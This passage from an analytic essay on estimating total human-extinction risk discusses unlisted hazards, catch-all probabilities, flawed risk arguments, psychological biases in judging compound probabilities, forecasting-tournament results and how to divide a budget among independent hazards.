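| Near-extinction after the Toba eruption | Late 1990s | Newer evidence makes it unlikely |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024 | Biologists called for a halt to the work |

Nuclear winter is the strongest reason to doubt that the present list is complete. Governments had owned nuclear weapons for almost forty years, and people had argued throughout about whether a nuclear war could end the world, before anyone described nuclear winter, the mechanism that researchers now take most seriously. The catch-all category for unlisted causes therefore has to cover unknown effects of things that already exist as well as future inventions. Leslie made the same point when he compared the unknown danger to the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, an unexpected harm from technology already in use.

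Discoveries can also come by accident. Shortly before Bostrom wrote his paper, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice modified the mousepox virus and produced a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. The virus doesn't affect people, but researchers suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The lists already included "engineered pathogen", but the mousepox researchers had found a specific and fairly easy way to make one.

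Mirror bacteria may be a similar case. Immune systems detect invaders largely by fitting receptors to the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules. Katarzyna Adamala and fellow biologists, who called for a halt in 2024, argued that such a bacterium would probably also resist the organisms that normally prey on bacteria. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they feared that it would spread invasively and cause lethal infections on an unprecedented scale. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risk. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the warning has, unusually, come before the hazard.

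Some threats have also come to seem less serious. Scientists once thought that the Toba eruption, 74,000 years ago, had nearly wiped out humanity, but the dates of the eruption and of the supposed fall in population don't quite line up. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed its estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C, which makes the worst scenarios less likely but doesn't exclude them. Population growth worried people for half a century, but demographers now expect the world's population to peak and start falling before 2100.

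### How far to extend the pattern

Dickens argues that if the trend in the additions continues, the worst hazards are still to be discovered. The oldest hazards, such as asteroids, have the lowest risk estimates, twentieth-century hazards have higher ones, and future technologies have the highest. Dickens is no more than 50% confident in this argument, which seems about right given how many ways it could fail.

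New hazards may look worse only because they are new. Asteroids probably seemed a very plausible way for humanity to die out until astronomers learned how rarely big ones hit. Nobody can yet say how rarely advanced AI or engineered viruses would cause a catastrophe, so estimates of their risk have had no chance to fall. In the comments on Dickens's essay, Aird added that a few decades with these technologies and no catastrophe would be evidence about new technology in general. On this view, a high estimate could be reasonable now and still be likely to fall. Dickens replies that the danger of some recent hazards is well established, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. That is a good answer for nuclear war, but it doesn't apply to hazards that have had no near misses.

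The list may also already include nearly every broad category of cause. Stefan Schubert suggested in the same discussion that entries such as "AI" and "engineered pandemics" cover most possibilities, so surprises will fall within them. Dickens tried to test this by classifying every way humanity could die out, but gave up after about a dozen categories, such as molecules that disable the machinery of cells. Categories that broad cover nearly everything but give too little detail about any cause for anyone to estimate its probability.

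Which heading a cause goes under does not affect the total risk, as long as the forecaster counts each cause exactly once. For example, a forecaster can put mirror bacteria under engineered pathogens or in the catch-all and get the same total.

AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war make up 98% of the risk that Ord's table assigns to specific hazards, and a list made in 1930 would have included none of them. If today's list were missing the same share, the hazards it names would make up only 2% of the total. The probabilities of all hazards, named and unnamed, would then add up to nearly 700%, and catastrophe this century would be almost certain. So either today's list is much more complete than the 1930 one, or Ord's estimates for the named hazards are much too high.

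None of the hazards that scientists in 1930 would have missed has caused human extinction in the 96 years since. A 1930 forecast of a 1% chance of extinction from unlisted causes over the following century would fit the record so far. The history of discovery is strong evidence that lists of hazards are incomplete, but much weaker evidence that the missing hazards are deadly. It is consistent with a figure near Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% and with one near Ord's 1 in 30.

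### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom returned to unknown inventions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls and none has been black, but they don't know what is left in the urn, and they can't put a ball back.

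Bostrom's main illustration is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that a bomb would require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and an electric current had been enough, any angry person could have destroyed a city. In Bostrom's account, humanity escaped this because physics happened to make bombs hard to build, and it had no plan in case they were easy.

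A good record is less comforting for inventions than for natural hazards. Suppose people have drawn 100 major inventions from the urn, each with the same chance of being black, and none was. By the one-in-ten standard used for the survival record, that chance could be as high as 2.3% per draw, which would give the next 100 inventions a 90% chance of including a black ball. The record of natural survival gives a tighter limit because it covers 2,000 centuries and is used to estimate the risk in just one more, whereas 100 past inventions are used here to estimate the risk from another 100.

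The urn model leaves out differences between inventions. A new kind of self-copying organism is plainly riskier than a new kind of battery, and some inventions, such as vaccines and asteroid surveys, protect against other dangers. Whether an invention is a black ball also depends partly on the society that develops it. Bostrom's own argument is about a world that can't reliably stop small groups from misusing technology, so the same invention might be harmless in a better-governed one. A black ball also destroys civilisation, which need not mean extinction. The urn helps explain why past luck is a poor guide, but it can't supply a probability for the catch-all.

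### Giving a probability to the unimagined

More data alone wouldn't fix the problem with the catch-all. In Bayesian reasoning, people start with a probability for each possible explanation. When evidence arrives, they multiply each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Nobody can work out that likelihood for an explanation that nobody has thought of.

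A geologist in the 1970s who wonders what killed the dinosaurs might give volcanoes 50%, a changing climate 30% and "something else" 20%. The geologist then learns of a thin layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in rocks of the right age. Suppose the chance of finding such a layer was 10% if volcanoes were responsible and 1% if the climate was. The geologist must also guess the chance if the cause was something else. A guess of 5% lowers the probability of "something else" to 16%. A guess of 90% raises it to 77%, but only a geologist who has already thought of an asteroid has any reason to guess that high.

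A version of this came up in Ord's interview with Wiblin and colleagues. Ord had argued that great uncertainty about a technology is a reason for more concern. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that people are most uncertain about things they haven't thought of yet, so by that reasoning these should worry them most. Ord accepted that the argument could prove too much. He said his concern about AI rests on specific reasons, such as the part that intelligence has played in human power, and that he would be much less worried without them. Concern about the catch-all has no such reasons behind it, only the record of earlier surprises.

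Forecasters also have to decide how to revise their probabilities when someone names a new hazard. Under reverse Bayesianism, a rule the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, becoming aware of a new possibility should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. Suppose a forecaster gives engineered viruses a 2% chance of causing extinction this century, nuclear war 1% and the catch-all 1%, for a total of 4%. The forecaster then hears about mirror bacteria and gives them 0.5%.

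| | Before | With a catch-all | Without a catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered viruses | 2% | 2% | 1.99% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1% | 0.995% |
| Mirror bacteria | – | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Some other cause | 1% | 0.5% | – |
| Total | 4% | 4% | 3.5% |

In the middle column, mirror bacteria were already part of "some other cause", so their 0.5% comes out of that entry and the total stays at 4%. The last column is for a forecaster who had no catch-all entry and started from a total of 3%. This forecaster must slightly reduce every other probability, including the chance of survival, to add the new hazard, and the total rises to 3.5%. In both columns, viruses remain twice as likely as nuclear war to be the cause of extinction.

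The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality doesn't always require the ratios to stay fixed, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. For example, a forecaster who learns about mirror bacteria might reasonably conclude that laboratories can produce stranger and more dangerous things than expected, and raise the figure for engineered viruses but not the one for nuclear war. The forecaster might also come to expect more surprises, in which case the catch-all shouldn't shrink by the full 0.5%. Keeping the ratios fixed is a sensible default when the new hazard has no bearing on the others, but the hazards that matter most usually do have some bearing on them.

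A forecaster who expects new discoveries to raise the total risk, on average, should raise the estimate now, because otherwise they are knowingly reporting a figure that is too low. The same applies to an expected fall. The catch-all for unlisted causes should therefore be set so that the forecaster expects no change in the total, on average, after accounting for both new threats, such as mirror bacteria, and evidence that a threat is less dangerous than believed, as with Toba. Few published totals can pass this test, since most estimates of individual risks include no catch-all, according to Dickens.

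### When the calculation itself is wrong

Something unforeseen can also hide inside a hazard that everyone has listed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientist who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

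X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report would most likely have been flawed.

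The correction matters only for very small risks. It might turn 0.001% into 0.002%, but it would hardly change 10%. It also tends to raise small estimates, because if the argument for a one-in-a-billion risk fails, almost any other estimate will be higher.

An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Ord and colleagues multiply the chances that each part is right. If those chances are 99.9% for the theory, 99% for the model and 99.9% for the calculation, the argument has a 1.2% chance of being flawed. Errors of all three kinds are common. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. About 1–2% of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, and about 11% of the statistical results checked in *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* papers had faults. Journals retract only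 about 6 papers in 100,000, but by one estimate they would retract between 100 and 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones.

These rates help estimate the probability of a flaw, but not the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, which is harder to estimate and in the example is a guess. Most mistakes in a paper don't reverse its conclusion, and a misprint in a safety report doesn't make a black hole more likely. The best evidence that large errors do happen in this field is the pair of studies of influenza research whose estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, according to Beard and colleagues. At least one of the estimates must be wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more.

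The most extreme figures come from particle physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable. Even if the argument had only a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and disaster had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening if there were a flaw, the risk would be 10⁻¹². That is still negligible for most purposes, but it is 10²⁸ times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰.

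Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second safety argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, so that the conclusion is wrong only if both arguments fail. For particle colliders, the second argument is that cosmic rays have produced more energetic collisions in nature for billions of years without disaster. Bostrom found this more reassuring than theory, but he noted that the danger might depend on something other than a collision's energy.

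The survival record also limits how much errors in natural-hazard estimates can matter. Ord estimates the risk from exploding stars at one in a billion per century. If the astronomy behind that estimate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being badly wrong, the true risk could still hardly exceed the limit for all natural causes. With the *Homo sapiens* limit of 1 in 870 per century, allowing for that chance of error raises the estimate to about 1 in 870,000. This is more than a thousand times Ord's estimate, but it adds only about 0.0001 percentage points to the total risk. New technologies have no comparable record, so a flawed argument that one of them is safe could hide a much larger risk.

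Nuclear engineers have dealt with incomplete lists for half a century. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, used fault trees to trace the ways a reactor could melt down and added up their probabilities. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that nobody could prove such a tree complete, and that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Reactor analysts now treat completeness as a source of uncertainty separate from the quality of their models and data. They look for omitted causes in reports of minor faults, and they can check their totals against thousands of reactor-years of operation. They also rely on barriers such as the containment building, which can hold back radiation from many kinds of accident, including some missing from the tree. People who estimate extinction risk can also study minor failures, since laboratory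 leaks and false missile alarms leave records, but they can never check their total against past human extinctions.

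## How people misjudge the total

Estimates of the chance of human extinction rely heavily on judgment, and psychologists have spent half a century testing how well people judge the chance that at least one of several events will happen. People tend to underestimate the total when they consider it as a whole or work from a short list of causes, and to overestimate it when they judge many causes separately and add up the answers.

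### Bets on marbles

Much of this research goes back to a study of gambles by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describe three of the events that people could bet on:

| Event | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
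| Drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

The marble goes back in the bag after each draw. Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on red in a single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven draws. Both times, they chose the less likely event. Yudkowsky's case of seven events, each with a 10% chance, has the same structure as the bet on at least one red.

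Tversky and Kahneman explain the choices by anchoring, which means starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting it too little. People who start from 90% don't lower it enough for seven draws, and people who start from 10% don't raise it enough. Even an irrelevant starting number can affect the estimate. In another experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then guessed what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

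Tversky and Kahneman expected anchoring to make people too confident in plans, which need every step to succeed, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any essential part does. Extinction has both structures. Someone judging by feel would tend to overrate each chain of events that leads to it, and to underrate the chance that at least one of the chains runs to its end. (The multiple-stage fallacy is a different error, made by people who multiply the stages.)

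The bets show the direction of the bias but not its size, since the three chances are within four percentage points of each other. How large the bias can be depends on how widely the risk is spread across hazards. On Ord's figures, someone who started from the 10% for AI and made no adjustment would miss less than half of the total. With ten independent hazards of 1% each, someone who stayed at 1% would miss about nine-tenths of it.

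### Missing branches

People pay little attention to what a list leaves out, although lists are supposed to help them judge the total. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier with a fault tree for a car that won't start. Students saw six kinds of fault and a seventh branch for "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. The experimenters later repeated part of the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

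| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, first short tree | Students, second short tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, first short tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% | 10.8% | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% | 24.8% | – |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – | 5.1% | 7.3% |
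| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% | 2.5% | – |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 21.5% |
| "All other" if consistent with the full tree | – | 46.8% | 61.1% | – | 44.1% |

Leaving starting-system faults, ignition faults and mischief off a diagram doesn't make them less common, so students who saw the first short tree should have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put 14.0% there and gave the rest to the branches they could see. Only 16% of the share that belonged to the omitted branches went to the catch-all, compared with 28% for the second short tree.

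Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to the catch-all. Experience helped, though the groups were small (13 and 16 people), and the mechanics still gave the catch-all less than half of what it should have had.

In a second study, which bears more directly on total risk, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. If people judge extinction the same way, a forecaster with a short list of causes will underestimate the total risk as well as the catch-all.

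Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Availability: people have trouble thinking of causes that aren't in front of them.
- Ambiguity: the headings are loose, so people file a missing cause under one that remains.
- Credibility: people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

The researchers varied how believable the story behind the tree was, and separately observed people coming up with causes of a fault, to isolate the effect of availability.

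Ambiguity doesn't distort the total for a list of extinction risks, because a forecaster who files mirror bacteria under engineered pathogens has still counted them. But availability and credibility can both make the total too low. A warning may not prevent this, since students in the car experiment were told that the categories probably didn't cover everything.

The experiment is limited because its "consistent" figures come from other people's guesses, not from records of why cars fail. The answers depended on the list, but the full tree may also have misled people by making the named faults look more important than they are. In the same research, people gave a branch more weight when the experimenters presented it as two branches.

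### When the parts add up to too much

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of this dependence on wording, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Unpacking a description into a list of the specific ways the event could happen usually makes the event seem more likely.

In one study, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%, even though the three categories together cover the same deaths.

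The theory gives the judged probability of a hypothesis H, as against its alternative A, as:

judged P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s is support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Listing the specific forms of H can increase s(H), because the list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and draws attention to those they knew about. Suppose a forecaster's support is 2 for "human extinction" and 98 for "survival", which gives extinction a judged probability of 2%. If naming AI, pandemics and nuclear war raises the support for extinction to 5, the judged probability rises to 5/103, or 4.9%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new.

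*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports the effect among doctors. Fifty-nine hospital doctors at Stanford read the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other half also had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, and their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

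Those doctors had to make their answers add up to 100%, so the longer list could only move probability around. Redelmeier and colleagues removed that constraint in a second experiment, with 52 physicians in Tel Aviv. Each read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack and judged only one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
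| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The total was higher because each group of doctors gave too much weight to the outcome in its question and too little to the three that the question didn't mention. The doctors can't have simply forgotten the other outcomes, because every doctor knows that a patient might die next year or in twelve years.

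People's estimates add up to more than 100% when there are more than two possibilities and people judge them one at a time. With only two, the estimates add up to about 100%, so people don't simply inflate whatever they are asked about. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, one group put a patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78%, and another put the same patient's chance of dying at 21%, for a total of 99%.

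Many tables of extinction risk combine estimates made separately for each hazard. If AI researchers estimate the risk from AI, biologists the risk from pandemics and physicists the risk from nuclear war, each group may overestimate its own hazard, as the Tel Aviv doctors overestimated the outcomes they were given. The sum will then be too high even if no two hazards overlap. In the experiments, the estimates for separate natural causes of death added up to 1.26 times the direct estimate, and those for the heart patient's outcomes to 1.64 times the correct total. Dividing the plain sum of Ord's table, 19.0%, by those two factors would give 15.1% and 11.6%. These figures only illustrate the possible size of the error, because the experiments concerned fairly common outcomes and a single author who sees the whole table can correct for the bias.

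The excess can be much larger for rare dangers. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which Americans learned that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year and then estimated the toll from 40 other causes. The ten rarest causes, including botulism, fireworks and tornadoes, together killed about 200 people a year, but the estimates for them add up to about 1,800. The 50,000 figure probably anchored people's estimates. Newspapers contributed too, or at least shared the bias, since they covered tornadoes and murders far more than diabetes. People made the opposite error with common causes, greatly underestimating deaths from stroke and heart disease.

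Most extinction hazards are rare and dramatic, like tornadoes, so people may overestimate each one, and adding up their separate guesses could exaggerate the total several times over. Nobody can measure the exaggeration because extinction hazards, unlike tornadoes, have no records of their true rates.

### Examples that lower the estimate

A list can also make an event seem less likely. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 British and American students short descriptions of people, followed by a question. One described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three versions should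 get the same answer.

Across all the descriptions, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an unlikely one such as horses. Other groups memorised a list of words that included the example, then answered the question without the example in it. Their averages were about 55% whether the example was typical or not, so an unlikely example lowered the estimate only when it was part of the question.

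Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people interpret a general category through its typical members. Naming a typical example therefore adds nothing to their estimate, while naming an atypical one lowers it, as if people were averaging the possibilities instead of adding them. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that students judged "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than "death from a natural cause". *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) tested other questions, such as which European countries a businessman deals with, and also found that typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered the estimate. This contradicts support theory in its original form.

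So the wording of a question about extinction could raise or lower the answer. "Extinction through a collider accident, an alien attack or some other cause" would probably get a lower estimate than "extinction", even though it means the same thing. A writer who includes exotic scenarios to make the danger vivid may make readers think it less likely. A forecaster who gives each cause its own figure and adds them avoids this problem, because an unlikely cause can't make a sum smaller, but risks the inflation that Redelmeier and colleagues found.

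### Totals and parts in extinction surveys

In the two best-known surveys of extinction forecasters, the estimates for separate causes add up to less than the estimate for the total, whereas the Tel Aviv doctors' estimates added up to more.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), the median estimate of the total risk was 19%, higher than the 17.6% sum of the median estimates for separate causes. According to the encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk*, the survey was informal and did not try to cover every large risk, and its report advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

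The gap is wider in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The superforecasters' medians for particular causes were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war, 0.01% for engineered pathogens and 0.0043% for natural causes other than disease. These add up to 0.47%, less than half of their total. The experts' medians were 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war, which leaves 2.45 percentage points of their 6% for everything else.

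As in 2008, unlisted causes might account for the difference, but so might the use of medians. Suppose three forecasters each worry about a different hazard:

| | AI | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Second forecaster | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Third forecaster | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

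Even if every forecaster is consistent and treats the causes as mutually exclusive, the medians for the causes can add up to 0.3% while the median total is 3.2%. But in the tournament, people who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war too. That makes this explanation of the gap less convincing, because medians add up exactly if everyone ranks in the same order on every cause. Some superforecasters may have allowed for other causes, and some may have picked 1% as a round number for something very unlikely. Comparing each person's total with the sum of their own figures for the causes would help separate these possibilities.

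The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. Five superforecasters put the chance of extinction at exactly zero, which can't be right because a large asteroid could cause it. Among the other forecasts, 5% were below about 1 in 100,000 and 5% were above about 49%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument, with rewards for persuading others, did not materially change either group's views. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody will soon be able to check a forecast for 2100. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

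Recruitment may explain part of the difference. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who volunteer for months of debate about human extinction may also be unusually open to the idea that it could happen. The superforecasters, however, earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, which is little evidence of how well they can forecast events as far away as 2100.

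The forecasts predate ChatGPT, which was released a month after the tournament closed, and the 2025 article analyses those same 2022 answers. Some of the tournament's shorter-run questions about AI have since been settled. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, and experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters more than experts.

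This is a reason to distrust the low figure for AI, which makes up most of the named risk in both groups, but it doesn't prove that the experts' 6% is better. Checking only the events that happened favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything, and a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI will progress but right about whether people will keep control of it. Newer estimates, such as those Axios collected in September 2026, mostly concern AI alone and mix extinction with loss of control, so they can't replace a survey of the total risk.

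### Percentages and odds

The tournament researchers surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' figure, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

The researchers then asked the same sample again, after giving them ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. This time people answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

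Anchoring is the obvious explanation, since percentages prompt people to give numbers between 1 and 99, while the examples prompt them to give numbers in the millions. But the researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. One reader of the announcement suggested testing them separately by giving one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds.

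Neither answer deserves much trust. The lower one is about 650 times smaller than the superforecasters' figure for natural causes alone, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Very long odds are suspect in general. When Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, those who gave odds of a million to one that they were right were correct only 90% of the time. The 5% may be no more reliable, because someone who thinks of extinction as "possible but very unlikely" might choose a small percentage without meaning 1 in 20.

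However, AI's share of the total changed little, from 40% in the first format to 50% in the second. People may judge the relative size of hazards more consistently than their absolute size. If so, surveys are more useful for ranking causes than for estimating the total.

An employee of the institute thought the format had probably affected tournament participants less, because the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' estimate a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold, the results would have been 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 170,000, and the superforecasters would have been the more worried group. The institute was already studying how people forecast low probabilities.

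### Checking an estimate

A forecaster can catch some of these errors by estimating the total twice, once directly and once from its parts. Suppose the direct estimate is 3%, and the parts are 2% for AI, 1.5% for engineered pathogens, 0.5% for nuclear war and 1% for some other cause. The parts add up to 5%. If they are cause-specific probabilities, their sum should equal the total, so the forecaster has to revise at least one estimate. If they are stand-alone probabilities, the total would be 4.9% if the hazards were independent, and could be 3% only if they overlapped heavily.

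Averaging the two estimates would hide why they differ. The forecaster should raise the direct estimate of the total if the list included a danger they had forgotten, but lower the estimates for the separate causes if the list only made familiar dangers more vivid. The direct estimate also needs a justification. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year to calculate how much to discount the future. That amounts to 9.5% over a century, with no list of causes to support it.

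Requiring the probabilities to sum to 100% prevents totals like the doctors' 164%. The forecaster can imagine 1,000 versions of the century and assign each one to AI, another named hazard, the catch-all or survival. Counting cases may itself reduce the error, since Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of the parts exceeds the whole by less when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities.

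Making the estimates add up to 100 doesn't stop people from underestimating the catch-all, because the students with the car diagrams had to do the same and still neglected what was missing. A forecaster should therefore estimate the catch-all before seeing the list, using the record of past surprises, and change it later only for a stated reason. It also helps to choose headings that cover roughly equal shares of the risk. Seven of the eleven entries in Ord's table together make up less than 2% of the sum, and a reader inclined to give every row a noticeable share would overrate all seven. Combining them into one row would reduce this error.

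Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For extinction, that means unpacking survival as well. Humanity might survive because no disaster starts, because people contain one, or because some people live through it. In the example with support values, naming these possibilities might raise the support for survival from 98 to 120, which would lower the judged risk from 4.9% to 4%.

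Groups can test for these effects. An organiser could give half the participants a list of three causes and the other half a list of ten, both with a catch-all, and ask some of each half for percentages and the rest for odds. If the totals differ by a factor of ten, the organiser should report that spread along with the median. The organiser should also check each participant's total against the probabilities they gave for each cause and send back inconsistent answers. Once the answers are combined into medians, nobody can tell whether a mismatch comes from inconsistent forecasters or from disagreement within the group.

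## Dividing a budget among several hazards

A planner who has settled on a probability for each hazard still has to decide how to divide the budget among them. Humanity has to survive every hazard, so if the hazards are independent, its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Money spent on protecting humanity from one hazard achieves nothing in a future where another hazard kills everyone. Most budgets don't work like this. For example, a road authority that makes one junction safer saves the same number of lives there whether or not another junction stays dangerous.

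### The lowest ratio comes first

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget when the goal is a product. In their model, the chance of surviving a hazard is:

s + a × v

Here s is the baseline survival probability, the chance of surviving the hazard if nothing more is spent on it, and v is the hazard's share of the budget. The addressability, a, is how much the chance of survival would rise if the whole budget went to that hazard. The planner chooses the shares that maximize the product of all the survival chances. The model assumes that the budget is too small to eliminate any hazard.

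A hazard deserves more money if money does more to reduce it and, less obviously, if humanity is less likely to survive it. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%, which leave humanity a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 40% to 80% doubles this to 3.2%. Raising the 4% to 9% adds only 5 percentage points instead of 40, but it gives 3.6% because it more than doubles the chance of surviving that catastrophe.

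What counts in a product is the proportional increase, and a little extra money increases a survival chance by a proportion that depends on a divided by s. So the next dollar should go to the hazard with the lowest ratio of s to a. Spending a share v of the budget on a hazard raises its ratio by exactly v. The planner therefore funds the hazard with the lowest ratio until it draws level with the next lowest, then splits further money equally between those two until they reach a third, and so on until the budget runs out. If k hazards end up with money, each one's share is:

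v = 1/k + (average baseline ratio of the k hazards − the hazard's own baseline ratio)

Suppose hazard A has a survival chance of 50% and an addressability of 0.2, while hazard B has a survival chance of 60% and an addressability of 0.22. Dividing survival chance by addressability gives 2.5 for A and 2.727 for B. The first 22.7% of the budget goes to A, which makes the two ratios equal, and the rest is split evenly. A ends up with about 61% of the budget and B with 39%, even though money does slightly more to reduce B.

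| Allocation | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| All on A | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| All on B | 50% | 82% | 41% |
| Half each | 60% | 71% | 42.6% |
| 61% on A, 39% on B | 62.3% | 68.5% | 42.7% |

An even split does almost as well here because the two ratios are close together. It does much worse when they are far apart.

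### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people divide money in this way. They asked Americans recruited online to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk and dividing $100 million among three independent disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. There were 120 tasks, and each person did six. The analysis covers the 2,072 people in two experiments who finished and passed an attention check.

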